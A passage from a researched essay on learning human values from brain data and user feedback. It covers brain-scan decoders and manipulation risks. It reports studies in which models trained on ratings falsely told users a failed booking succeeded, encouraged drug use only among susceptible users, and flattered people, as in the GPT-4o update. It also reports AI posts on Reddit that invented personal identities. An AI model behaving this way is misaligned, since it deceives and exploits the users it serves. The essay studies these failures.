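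The researchers measured the result by accuracy on ETHICS, which shows whether a model's verdicts match people's, and by a "brain score", which shows whether the model's internal activity resembles activity in people's brains. To calculate the brain score, they ran scenarios through the model, recorded its internal activity, and fitted a regression to predict the brain scans from that activity. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity for scenarios not used to fit the regression.

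| Model | Brain score before tuning | Brain score after tuning on scans and ETHICS | Accuracy, tuned on ETHICS alone | Accuracy, tuned on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | 0.213 | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.156 | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.273 | 64.1% | 52.9% |

Tuning on the scans did not make the models noticeably more brain-like. The largest model's score rose by 0.002, but scores typically varied by nearly 0.1 around their average. Average accuracy rose slightly for two models, fell for a third, and fell by about a point for a smaller fourth model. Accuracy varied too much between training runs for these differences to mean much.

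As a control, the researchers also checked brain regions that process vision, where learning about moral scenarios shouldn't help a model predict activity. The models scored no better in other regions than in these, which makes even the starting score of 0.271 hard to interpret. That score corresponds to about 7% of the variation in the scans, and some of that may reflect simple features of the text, such as its length, rather than morality.

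Karpov and colleagues used a single set of scans and models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they call for larger datasets. Their null result suggests that a few noisy scans add little to a large number of labelled examples. It is weaker evidence about what a modern model could learn from much more data.

Scans have since helped with other tasks. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) trained speech models on the brain responses of several people who had heard the same recordings, and improved the match between models and brains by up to 50%. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, added components pretrained on brain data to models that process video, sound and text. Accuracy rose in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 6.42 percentage points on average. Both results concern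 perception and comprehension, where people's brains respond in similar ways, but people's values differ much more.

### Brain signals as feedback

Robotics researchers have used EEG as a reward signal since at least 2010. When people see something go wrong, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response within a fraction of a second, called an error-related potential. A decoder can use this response to estimate how likely it is that an observer thinks a robot has just made a mistake, and a training program can reduce the robot's reward accordingly, without the observer having to press a button. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) points out that many such systems need calibrating for each user.

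*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) added a feedback term based on error-related brain signals to a robot's ordinary reward for completing a manipulation task. A decoder used these signals to estimate how likely a human observer was to see each of the robot's actions as an error. The robot succeeded 22% of the time without the feedback term, 37% when the term had a moderate weight, and 14% at the highest weight tested. The results varied by about 40 percentage points around these averages, so even the best improvement could be chance.

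An error signal also shows only that something went wrong relative to what the observer expected, not whether the observer approves of the task. Someone watching a robot commit a burglary would presumably notice a mistake if it dropped its crowbar, even if they thought burglary was wrong.

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Donoso's proposal. Ten people with an average age of 21.5 looked at AI-generated images while wearing EEG caps, and marked each image as satisfactory or not. A decoder correctly predicted their answers 80.7% of the time from the two seconds of brain activity just before the button press, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers had dropped every trial in which a person gave two different answers about the same image, so the 80.7% applies to the clearer cases.

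The decoder was then used to guide image generation. If it predicted that the user was dissatisfied, a language model rewrote the prompt and the system tried again. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, users were satisfied with 64.8% of first images and 92.4% of final ones, but the brain-guided system had extra attempts. If every attempt had an independent 64.8% chance of success, and dissatisfied users pressed a button for one more, 87.6% would end up satisfied. A fairer test would compare EEG with a button, or with a random signal that triggered as many retries.

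The decoder is designed only to predict which button the user will press, and the system doesn't train the image model. The researchers intend it for people whom a paralysing illness prevents from pressing a button, and it could be very useful to them. This doesn't show that the brain contains better information about preferences than the button press does.

### What an active region means

Inferring a mental state from activity in a brain region is called reverse inference. The psychologist Russell Poldrack warned in 2006 that it is often unreliable, because most regions take part in many mental processes. By Donoso's own account, for example, the ventral striatum responds to expected rewards, effort, novelty and the confirmation of a new rule. If it becomes active while an annotator reads an answer, the annotator may like the answer or may simply have understood it.

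The strength of the inference depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{likes} \mid \text{active})}{P(\text{doesn't} \mid \text{active})} = \frac{P(\text{active} \mid \text{likes})}{P(\text{active} \mid \text{doesn't})} \times \frac{P(\text{likes})}{P(\text{doesn't})}$$

A brain region can respond reliably to reward and still be a poor substitute for asking people what they like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an annotator likes half of the answers, and that the region is active for 60% of the answers they like and 40% of the rest. Activity then raises the probability that they like an answer from 50% to 60%. If the annotator presses a thumbs-up button for 90% of the answers they like and 10% of the rest, a press raises the probability from 50% to 90%.

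Florian Hutzler replied in 2014 that reverse inference is not always a fallacy, because the task narrows down what the brain activity could mean. Activity in the ventral striatum is better evidence of expected reward when someone is gambling for money than when they are lying idle. Another reply is that researchers can measure how often a decoder is right on new data. Both replies are good for narrow, repetitive tasks. But someone who rates chatbot answers may read a joke, tax advice and a message to a grieving widow within ten minutes, and a decoder that works for snack choices may not work for these.

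### Wanting and liking

Even a signal that reliably tracks reward may track the wrong aspect of it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues have argued since the late 1980s that the brain has partly separate systems for wanting something and for liking it. When they destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' reward circuits, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, but still licked their lips as normal rats do when given sugar solution by mouth. They also found that stimulating part of the brain made rats eat more without any sign that the rats enjoyed the food more. Addiction in people may work similarly, with cravings that grow as the pleasure fades.

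For the midnight scroller, a signal from the dopamine system might measure the pull towards the phone, $k$, when the developer wants to know how much the person values scrolling, $d$. A model trained to raise that signal would learn to produce whatever people find hardest to put down. Engagement data already has this problem, and data from an expensive scanner would have it too.

Donoso's answer would be to record several regions together, including some linked to self-control and emotion. A 2009 experiment by Todd Hare and colleagues suggests that this could help. Dieters chose between foods in a brain scanner. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected both taste and healthiness in dieters who controlled themselves well, but only taste in those who didn't. So activity there can reflect more than craving. But even in this experiment, the researchers relied on the dieters' choices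 to tell who had good self-control.

### Whether the results hold up

Researchers can also reach different conclusions from identical scans. In 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported giving 70 teams the same fMRI data from 108 people who had decided whether to accept gambles. The teams tested nine hypotheses, mostly about whether activity in regions such as the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked potential gains and losses. Donoso wants to use the same kind of signal from these regions.

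No two teams analysed the data identically. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant effect, and for three others about 6% did. The teams disagreed most on the remaining five, for which between 21% and 37% reported an effect, so a developer who hired one team could have received either answer.

The teams disagreed less than it seems, because many had produced similar maps of brain activity but set different thresholds for significance. A training program doesn't need a threshold, since it can use the strength of a signal directly. Someone would still have to choose how to clean the data, how much to smooth it and where each region ends, and these choices affect the number that goes into the reward. Developers could reduce the problem by fixing the method in advance and testing whether the result holds under reasonable alternatives.

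Brain imaging samples are also often small. One of the reading datasets mentioned in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* covers only six people, though it is among the largest in data per person. A small group can be enough to learn how brains process speech, because much of that processing is common to everyone, but it is a poor basis for learning what people value. Donoso replies, correctly, that ordinary preference training also depends on fairly small groups of annotators, and hopes that universal mechanisms in the brain will reduce the cultural bias found in text.

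The same brain region may well encode value in people in Lausanne and Lagos, but it will still respond to different things. A model trained only on scans of Swiss students will learn what Swiss students respond to. A representative sample will also be harder to collect than it is for a survey, because scanning is expensive and brain data is unusually private.

### First reactions and considered judgments

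Donoso describes brain data as "an automatic and unfiltered product of human cognition" and sees this as an advantage over ratings, which people produce deliberately. In an experiment Donoso cites, people squeezed a handgrip for money after an image of a coin flashed by too quickly for them to notice. They squeezed harder for a pound than for a penny, so some part of the brain had registered the difference.

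Brain imaging can help correct insincere ratings. An annotator may praise a poem because they think educated people should like it, or rate a dull answer highly to please an employer. If their brain activity shows no sign of interest, that is some evidence that they didn't mean it. Automatic brain responses may also be good evidence of how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, which is hard to put into words.

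Values are lasting standards, and people often apply them when they filter their first reactions. A man who grew up in a racist town may still flinch involuntarily when he sees his daughter with her Black boyfriend, be ashamed of it, and welcome the boyfriend warmly. Most people, including him, would say that the welcome shows what he values. A nurse may similarly feel disgust at a wound but value caring for the patient far more than avoiding the disgust.

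Deliberation is also brain activity, so it is misleading to contrast the brain with considered judgment. A scan taken two seconds after the man sees the couple and one taken a minute later would both be brain data. Choosing the earlier scan means deciding which moment should count, which can't be determined from a scan.

When an annotator's brain activity conflicts with their rating, it is probably best to ask them again. For example, if they approve of an answer but their brain activity suggests discomfort, a follow-up question might reveal a problem they had overlooked or a prejudice they reject. Adding the brain signal to the reward, as in Donoso's equation, would count the discomfort the same way in either case.

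### Models that predict brain responses

Collecting brain scans for every answer or video would be impractical, so researchers have built models that predict them. The best known are Meta's TRIBE models. The first won a 2025 competition to predict brain responses to films, ahead of 262 other teams. Meta AI announced the second in March 2026 in *Introducing TRIBE v2*.

d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, describe how TRIBE v2 works. Three existing AI models turn a clip's pictures, sound and words into lists of numbers. A further network combines these and predicts fMRI activity, second by second, at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. The researchers trained it on 452 hours of scans from 25 people and tested it on another 695 people.

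TRIBE v2's predictions of a group's average brain response were usually closer to that average than one member's scan was. In the dataset with the clearest scans, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with the group average, roughly twice that of a typical person's scan. This is impressive, though one person's scan contains a lot of noise that averaging cancels out. TRIBE v2 also reproduced several classic findings, such as which brain areas respond to faces, places and written words, and some of the difference between responses to reading about emotional and physical pain.

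Outside tests have had mixed results. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) found that the model matched the direction of seven out of nine effects in an earlier experiment on colour. In *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, Strawa (2026) tested the model with simple moving dots, flickering patterns and tones. It located the brain's motion area well, with 22% of the points that responded most to movement falling inside an area that covers 0.42% of the surface. But its predictions lacked the orderly maps that real brains have for where things are in view and how high a sound is. The model's video component averages over the whole picture, which explains the missing map of position. A model can therefore predict responses to films well and still lack a basic feature that nobody had tested for, and the tests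 by d'Ascoli and colleagues did not cover how much people value what they see.

TRIBE v2 is a weak source of evidence about values for several reasons. It treats the viewer as a passive observer who never chooses or acts. Its accuracy is two to three times lower in deep structures, including the ventral striatum. Without further training on a particular person's scans, it predicts an average response. A supporter and an opponent of immigration who watch the same campaign advert see the same faces and hear the same words, so most of what the model predicts will be common to both, but a value-learning system would need to know how they differ.

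Donoso suggests that a model of this kind could supply the brain signal in early experiments, but acknowledges that its training data may not cover valuation. The model's prediction for a clip also depends only on the clip and what the model has already learned, so even a million predicted scans would contain no new observations of people. They could help pass on a pattern found in the original 25 people, but they can't reveal a value that those people's scans didn't record.

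Predicted brain activity doesn't even seem to be a simple guide to what holds people's attention. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) reduced TRIBE's predictions to the overall strength of the response each second, which did not predict which parts of YouTube videos people replay. Real scans have done better on a related task. Science 2.0's *Brain Images Of Sharing Predicts Which Articles Go Viral* (2017) describes a study in which the brain activity of 80 people predicted how widely readers shared 80 health articles from the *New York Times*. The main measure in the YouTube test combined all brain regions, so a more selective one might work. But sharing and replaying are forms of engagement, and predicting them better would not show whether people value what they share.

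Neuroscientists disagree about how much these models explain about the brain itself. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that well-funded teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in them, while researchers dispute whether a model that predicts brain activity helps anyone understand it. Some companies are already using the models. NeuroPeer's *Technical Manifesto* describes software that converts TRIBE v2's predicted activity in the ventral striatum during a video's first three seconds into a "Hook Score" for marketers. This is a reverse inference, meaning that it infers a mental state from brain activity, and here the activity is itself predicted, in a region where the predictions are weak. If the score works at all, it may measure how strongly a video makes people want to keep watching, which differs from how much they value it.

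## How inferred values can be used to manipulate people

A marketer who scores videos by predicted brain activity gains from a high score whether or not viewers are glad they watched. Any model of what people value has this problem, because anyone who knows what influences a person can use that knowledge to manipulate them. Suppose an app's owner learns from such a model that a user who scrolls at midnight values sleep but feels a strong pull towards the feed. The owner could use this to help the user, by offering to switch the feed off at eleven, or to keep them watching, by starting the next video automatically.

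A system can also learn to manipulate people without anyone planning it. Developers often train a system to raise a score based on people's reactions, such as clicks or thumbs-up ratings. The system can raise the score by giving people what they value, but it can also do so by making them angry, if angry people click more, or by flattering them, if flattered people give higher ratings. Training rewards these methods equally because the score measures only the reaction.

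Influence is manipulative when it bypasses a person's judgment, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a known weakness. A doctor who explains the risks of smoking wants to change the patient's behaviour, but isn't manipulating the patient, because the doctor gives reasons the patient can examine.

### A recommender that knows people's weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommends one video a day and earns a point whenever the user watches to the end. It chooses from 1,000 new videos each day. Five numbers describe how a video relates to things people enjoy, such as genre and storyline. Five more describe its tricks, such as cliffhangers. Each user has ten matching numbers, five for tastes and five for susceptibility to the tricks. The chance that a user finishes a video is

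$$P(\text{watch}) = e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and $\Delta_p$ is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user's benefit from watching depends only on taste:

$$\text{benefit} = 10 - 100\,\Delta_R^2$$

Zero stands for whatever else the user would have done with the time, so a merely adequate video leaves them worse off.

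Suppose a documentary suits a user's tastes well ($\Delta_R^2 = 0.05$) but doesn't play on their weaknesses ($\Delta_p^2 = 0.70$). The user has a 47% chance of finishing it and gains 5 points if they do. A mediocre thriller full of cliffhangers has a value of 0.13 for both. The user has a 77% chance of finishing it and loses 3 points if they do. A system that maximizes completed videos will choose the thriller.

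Gorman and Armstrong compared five versions of the system, averaging the results over 150 simulated users. Four always picked the video they predicted the user was most likely to finish, and any that started without full knowledge of the user learned more from each day's result. The fifth picked the video the user would like best.

| What the system knew at the start | What it aimed for | Videos finished | Effect on the user |
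|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Finished videos | Under 40% at first, then rising | Harmful |
| Tastes only | Finished videos | More than when knowing nothing, fewer than when knowing both | Least harmful of the four at first, then worse |
| Weaknesses only | Finished videos | Same as for tastes only | Most exploitative at first, then less harmful |
| Both | Finished videos | About 77% | About −2.4 |
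| Both | The user's tastes | About 46% | About +3 |

They conclude that giving an AI information about people's irrationalities is more dangerous than giving it information about their values. A system with information only about people's values has to offer them something they want in return for their attention, whereas one with information only about their irrationalities can only exploit them.

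This conclusion is right about the early days of the simulation, but knowing users' weaknesses and knowing their tastes helped the system equally in getting videos finished, because the formula treats the two the same way. Users fared differently because Gorman and Armstrong had specified that users benefit only from a match with their tastes. The difference also faded, because both versions learned the rest from what users watched and moved towards −2.4, the result for the version that knew everything from the start.

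In the last two rows of the table, both systems knew everything about the user, but one harmed them and the other helped. In this model, then, a system's goal matters more in the long run than what it knows at the start. The exact figures depend on invented constants, including the value of the user's other activities, so they aren't estimates for any real platform.

### Whether values and weaknesses can be separated

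Gorman and Armstrong recommend teaching an AI human values directly, and not having it learn people's biases and then work out their values from behaviour. This would be safer if an AI could know the first without the second, but the scrolling example suggests that it usually can't. The scrolling rate of 73% shows only that $\beta(d+k) = 1$, where $d$ is how much more the person values scrolling than sleep and $k$ is any additional pull. Suppose the app then asks, and the person says truthfully that they value sleep more, so that $d = -1$. If $\beta$ is 1, the pull must be

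$$k = 1 - d = 2$$

Any company that has both a survey of its users' values and a log of their behaviour can compare the two to estimate how strongly its app can tempt them to act against those values.

Gorman and Armstrong acknowledge that learning people's preferences generally helps an AI predict their behaviour, and so gives it more power over them. In their simulation, the version of the AI that was given only people's tastes at the start learned their weaknesses anyway. A developer could try to prevent this by withholding the viewing logs, but would then have to rely on what people say they want, which Gorman and Armstrong consider inadequate.

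Manipulators can also exploit people's values without relying on any irrationality. A fraudster who runs a fake earthquake appeal will collect the most from generous people, and one who phones a grandmother pretending to be her grandson in jail relies on her love for him. The victims hold false beliefs, but their response would be admirable if the story were true. A chatbot can lie to exploit values in this way, but the simulated recommender could not because it had no way to lie about a video.

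It seems better to restrict what a system optimises and what it may do with its knowledge than to hope it learns only harmless things about people. Keeping sensitive inferences away from the part of the system that picks content would still help, as long as that part doesn't relearn them from clicks.

### Learning values by experimenting on people

Some writers on AI safety worry about what an AI might do while it is still learning human values. It would need some understanding of those values to study people safely, but it would be studying people to gain that understanding. It might run cruel experiments to see how people respond, or build an enormous number of computers to model them. It might also get their values wrong, or change those values to make them simpler, since people with fewer and more predictable wants are easier to satisfy.

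One suggested precaution is to have the system learn first from recorded material, such as a collection of ethical judgments or a description of a legal system, and interact with people only later. Other suggestions are to give it a list of basic human needs from the start, approve its methods in advance, and make sure that people can correct it or turn it off.

One reply to this worry is that learning from existing books, films and websites has about an 80% chance of being enough to prevent significant harm once the system starts dealing with people. On this view, a system that had read widely would already have learned that people hate being hurt, and could be careful about what it hadn't learned. The objection to this reply is that a dangerous system might escape control before it finished reading, or that its abilities might jump unexpectedly between stages.

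Chatbot developers have since followed roughly this order, pretraining systems on recordings before any contact with users. The reply was probably right that reading would teach a system the basics, such as that people dislike pain, without the system having to injure anyone. But the worry about changing people has proved better founded, because learning that something is harmful doesn't stop a system from doing it if later training rewards it. The experiments on user ratings described below started with models that had already been pretrained on a great deal of text and had been through safety training.

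According to Swissinfo, Facebook drew criticism in 2014 for secretly altering thousands of users' newsfeeds to see how positive and negative posts affected their moods. Facebook did not need advanced AI to do this, because it controlled what users saw.

### A feed ranked by engagement

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people want what an engagement-based feed shows them. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for two minutes. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a feed that showed the newest tweets first.

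In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant rated both sets in a random order. The table gives the average difference between the two sets, expressed in standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings vary.

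| What participants rated | Twitter's ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, as an out-group of the author | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| How the tweet made them feel about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Whether they wanted to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Whether they wanted to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

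If the anger ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet picked by Twitter's ranking would be angrier than one from the newest-first feed about 63% of the time. Overall, people wanted the ranked tweets only very slightly more than the newest-first ones, and they wanted the ranked political tweets less.

This is good evidence that engagement is a poor measure of what people say they want, at least for politics. It is weaker evidence of manipulation. The ranking changed how people felt immediately after reading a tweet, but the study could not show whether the feeling lasted. Milli and colleagues point to experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on polarisation over up to three months. Writers may also slowly learn to produce whatever the ranking promotes, which those experiments couldn't detect.

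The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. Ranking tweets by what people say they want therefore fixes one problem with ranking by engagement but may add another, since many people apparently want to see their opponents insulted. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome.

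### Models trained on user ratings

Training a chatbot on people's reactions gives it more ways to influence them than a feed has, because a chatbot writes its own replies while a feed chooses among existing posts. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly every case.

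In one setting, the model tried to book a flight and the tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them.

Most real people would presumably not reward a therapist for this, so the researchers next made only 2% of the users susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An example with invented numbers shows why training leads to this. Suppose that 70% of ordinary users approve of honest advice and 10% approve of harmful encouragement, while 30% of susceptible users approve of honest advice and 90% approve of encouragement. The average approval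 rates are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{honest with everyone:}\quad & 0.98 \times 0.70 + 0.02 \times 0.30 = 69.2\% \\
\text{harmful to everyone:}\quad & 0.98 \times 0.10 + 0.02 \times 0.90 = 11.6\% \\
\text{harmful only to the susceptible:}\quad & 0.98 \times 0.70 + 0.02 \times 0.90 = 70.4\%
\end{aligned}$$

Targeting the susceptible users gives the best score. A developer who watched only average approval would see it rise by about one point and might mistake this for a small improvement.

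Standard tests may not reveal the problem either. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of the trip instead, for example by casting doubt on the weather, a tactic that would be harder to notice.

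Language models, not real people, played the users in these experiments. The researchers wrote the susceptible users' descriptions to suggest that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting still appeared when the researchers did not state this outright. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn during training to target a vulnerable minority if one exists and gives exploitable ratings, but they don't show how many such people there are.

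In similar experiments, El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write messages that simulated customers, voters and social media users preferred. On social media, one version of Qwen won 57.5% of comparisons with its untrained self, and the share of its posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The paper correctly reports this as a 188.6% increase, but that sounds worse than a rise of 3.1 percentage points. Llama's social media posts also became more popular, but its disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with the same training method. Competition for an audience therefore doesn't always make a model less honest, though most of the other measures of harmful content got worse. The gains in popularity partly carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

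### Whether real people reward flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The simulated users rewarded it, and there is now evidence that real users do too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

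This effect has been shown for people's intentions, but not for whether they later made up with anyone. It also shows why ratings are dangerous as a training signal, since people gave higher ratings to something that made them behave worse by most people's standards, and probably by their own.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Software flagged conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user left moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the flagged ones received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

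Ratings were lower when people noticed the harm. Some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then told Claude they regretted it, and these conversations scored well below average. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not realise the beliefs were false. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users recognise in time, but high ratings can count in favour of replies whose harm users never recognise. These are correlations, and the researchers do not know how the same users would have rated a different reply.

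Ratings from paid annotators seem to be less of a problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human comparisons between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in a collection by Anthropic, 8.6 in votes by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which covers annotators from five countries. Much of this preference was reasonable, because people often preferred agreement when the user was right.

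When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Who rates the answers, and what they are asked to judge, can therefore determine whether a model learns to flatter. Sharma and colleagues examined the next stage, using a standard reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers. They found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged replies that took over users' decisions.

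Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect from telling a model about the user. Putting a matching profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by almost 7 percentage points across 14 models. A conversation that revealed somebody else's personality also increased it, so some of the effect comes from social context rather than knowledge of the user. This complicates Sharma and colleagues' suggestion that models which remember a user's values might be less likely to lead the user away from them. A model could use that memory to tell users when a plan conflicts with what they care about, but current models seem to use information about people partly to agree with them.

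### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure in a real product happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

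The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it doesn't prove that the ratings alone were responsible. The company also said that ChatGPT's memory of users had made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

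Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision, added tests for sycophancy, and said it would block future releases over such problems even when user data looked good.

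A trial that measures whether users like a model can't show whether it won their approval in the wrong way, so the trial could have the same fault as the users' ratings. The testers who had doubts were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

### The University of Zurich experiment

The GPT-4o update flattered people who knew they were talking to a machine. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested whether language models could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post opinions for others to argue against. Posters mark replies they find convincing with a symbol called a delta.

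According to the researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For the personalised kind, a model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. Other models used these guesses to write 16 possible replies, and a further model picked the most persuasive. The generic kind used only the post. The third kind came from a model the researchers had trained on replies that had earned deltas.

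| Reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% |
| Generic | 16.8% |
| Trained on past winning replies | 9.0% |
| People's replies (baseline) | 2.7% |

The AI replies did much better than the average human reply, but using inferred traits to personalise them added very little. If the three groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of personalised over generic replies runs from roughly −7 to +10 percentage points. So the experiment is decent evidence that language models can argue persuasively, but almost no evidence that profiling people made the replies more persuasive. The traits were demographic guesses rather than values or weaknesses, so a more revealing profile might have worked better.

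Even the comparison with people is less clear than it looks in the table. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded 583 that later disappeared, which would favour the AI if the human baseline included such posts. A delta shows only that a poster reconsidered at least part of an opinion at the time.

Some replies described invented personal experiences, which may have contributed to their success. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. This is manipulation in the ordinary sense, whether or not the software had any information about the reader, because people in the community give weight to first-hand experience and these experiences were made up.

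The researchers said that they had checked every reply for harmful content and that telling people would have made the study impossible. The university's ethics committee had recommended changes to the plan beforehand, but its advice was not legally binding. The community's moderators, who had not agreed to the study, complained to the university. According to The Decoder, they also complained that the researchers had introduced personalisation without a further ethics review. Retraction Watch reported that the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish, according to 404 Media. A university spokesperson told Research Live that the committee intended to review such studies more strictly.

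### Emotional and neural data

The chatbots in these experiments had text and ratings, and the Zurich models had old Reddit posts. None of the systems had measurements of anyone's feelings or brain activity. This matters for judging the risks of emotional and neural data, because the strongest evidence of harm comes from data that is much easier to collect.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of how an AI system could manipulate people through their emotions. Training a model to sound caring can make it less truthful. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), such training raised the rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by about 11 points when the user had stated a belief. Software can also predict roughly how a video will make viewers feel. A feed could use these predictions to spare people distress,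 or to keep lonely people watching late at night. The second use is plausible and worrying, but the video datasets do not test it.

Some individuals have also reportedly been severely harmed. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, describes chatbots that kept affirming frightened users' beliefs as these grew more detached from reality. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users appeared to have adopted such beliefs, and some had ended relationships or lost money. Neither source can show how many of these people would have become deluded anyway.

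There is less evidence to support the fear of manipulation through brain data. The decoders and brain-response models described earlier predict ratings, button presses or average responses, and the studies behind them did not try to change what anyone wanted. A platform can record thousands of clicks for the price of one brain scan, so it has little reason to use a scanner today.

The main promise of better brain data for value learning is that it might distinguish what a person values from what merely holds their attention. A helpful system could use a decoder that did this well to decide when to stop the feed of someone scrolling at midnight, but an exploitative system could use it to find the videos that person would struggle most to stop watching. Any improvement to the decoder would serve both purposes, which is a good reason to settle the rules for its use before the technology works.

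### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules. Article 5, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique is meant to substantially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

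Each of the ban's conditions leaves some cases out. If a feed makes someone lose an hour of sleep most nights, the harm may not be "significant" on any one night, and automatically playing the next video isn't obviously deceptive. It is also debatable whether "purposefully" covers a chatbot that learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it to, although the ban does cover effects as well as aims.

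A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act Prohibited AI Practices* (2024). Williams and colleagues' model learned to target simulated users who were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, traits that don't clearly fit any of these categories.

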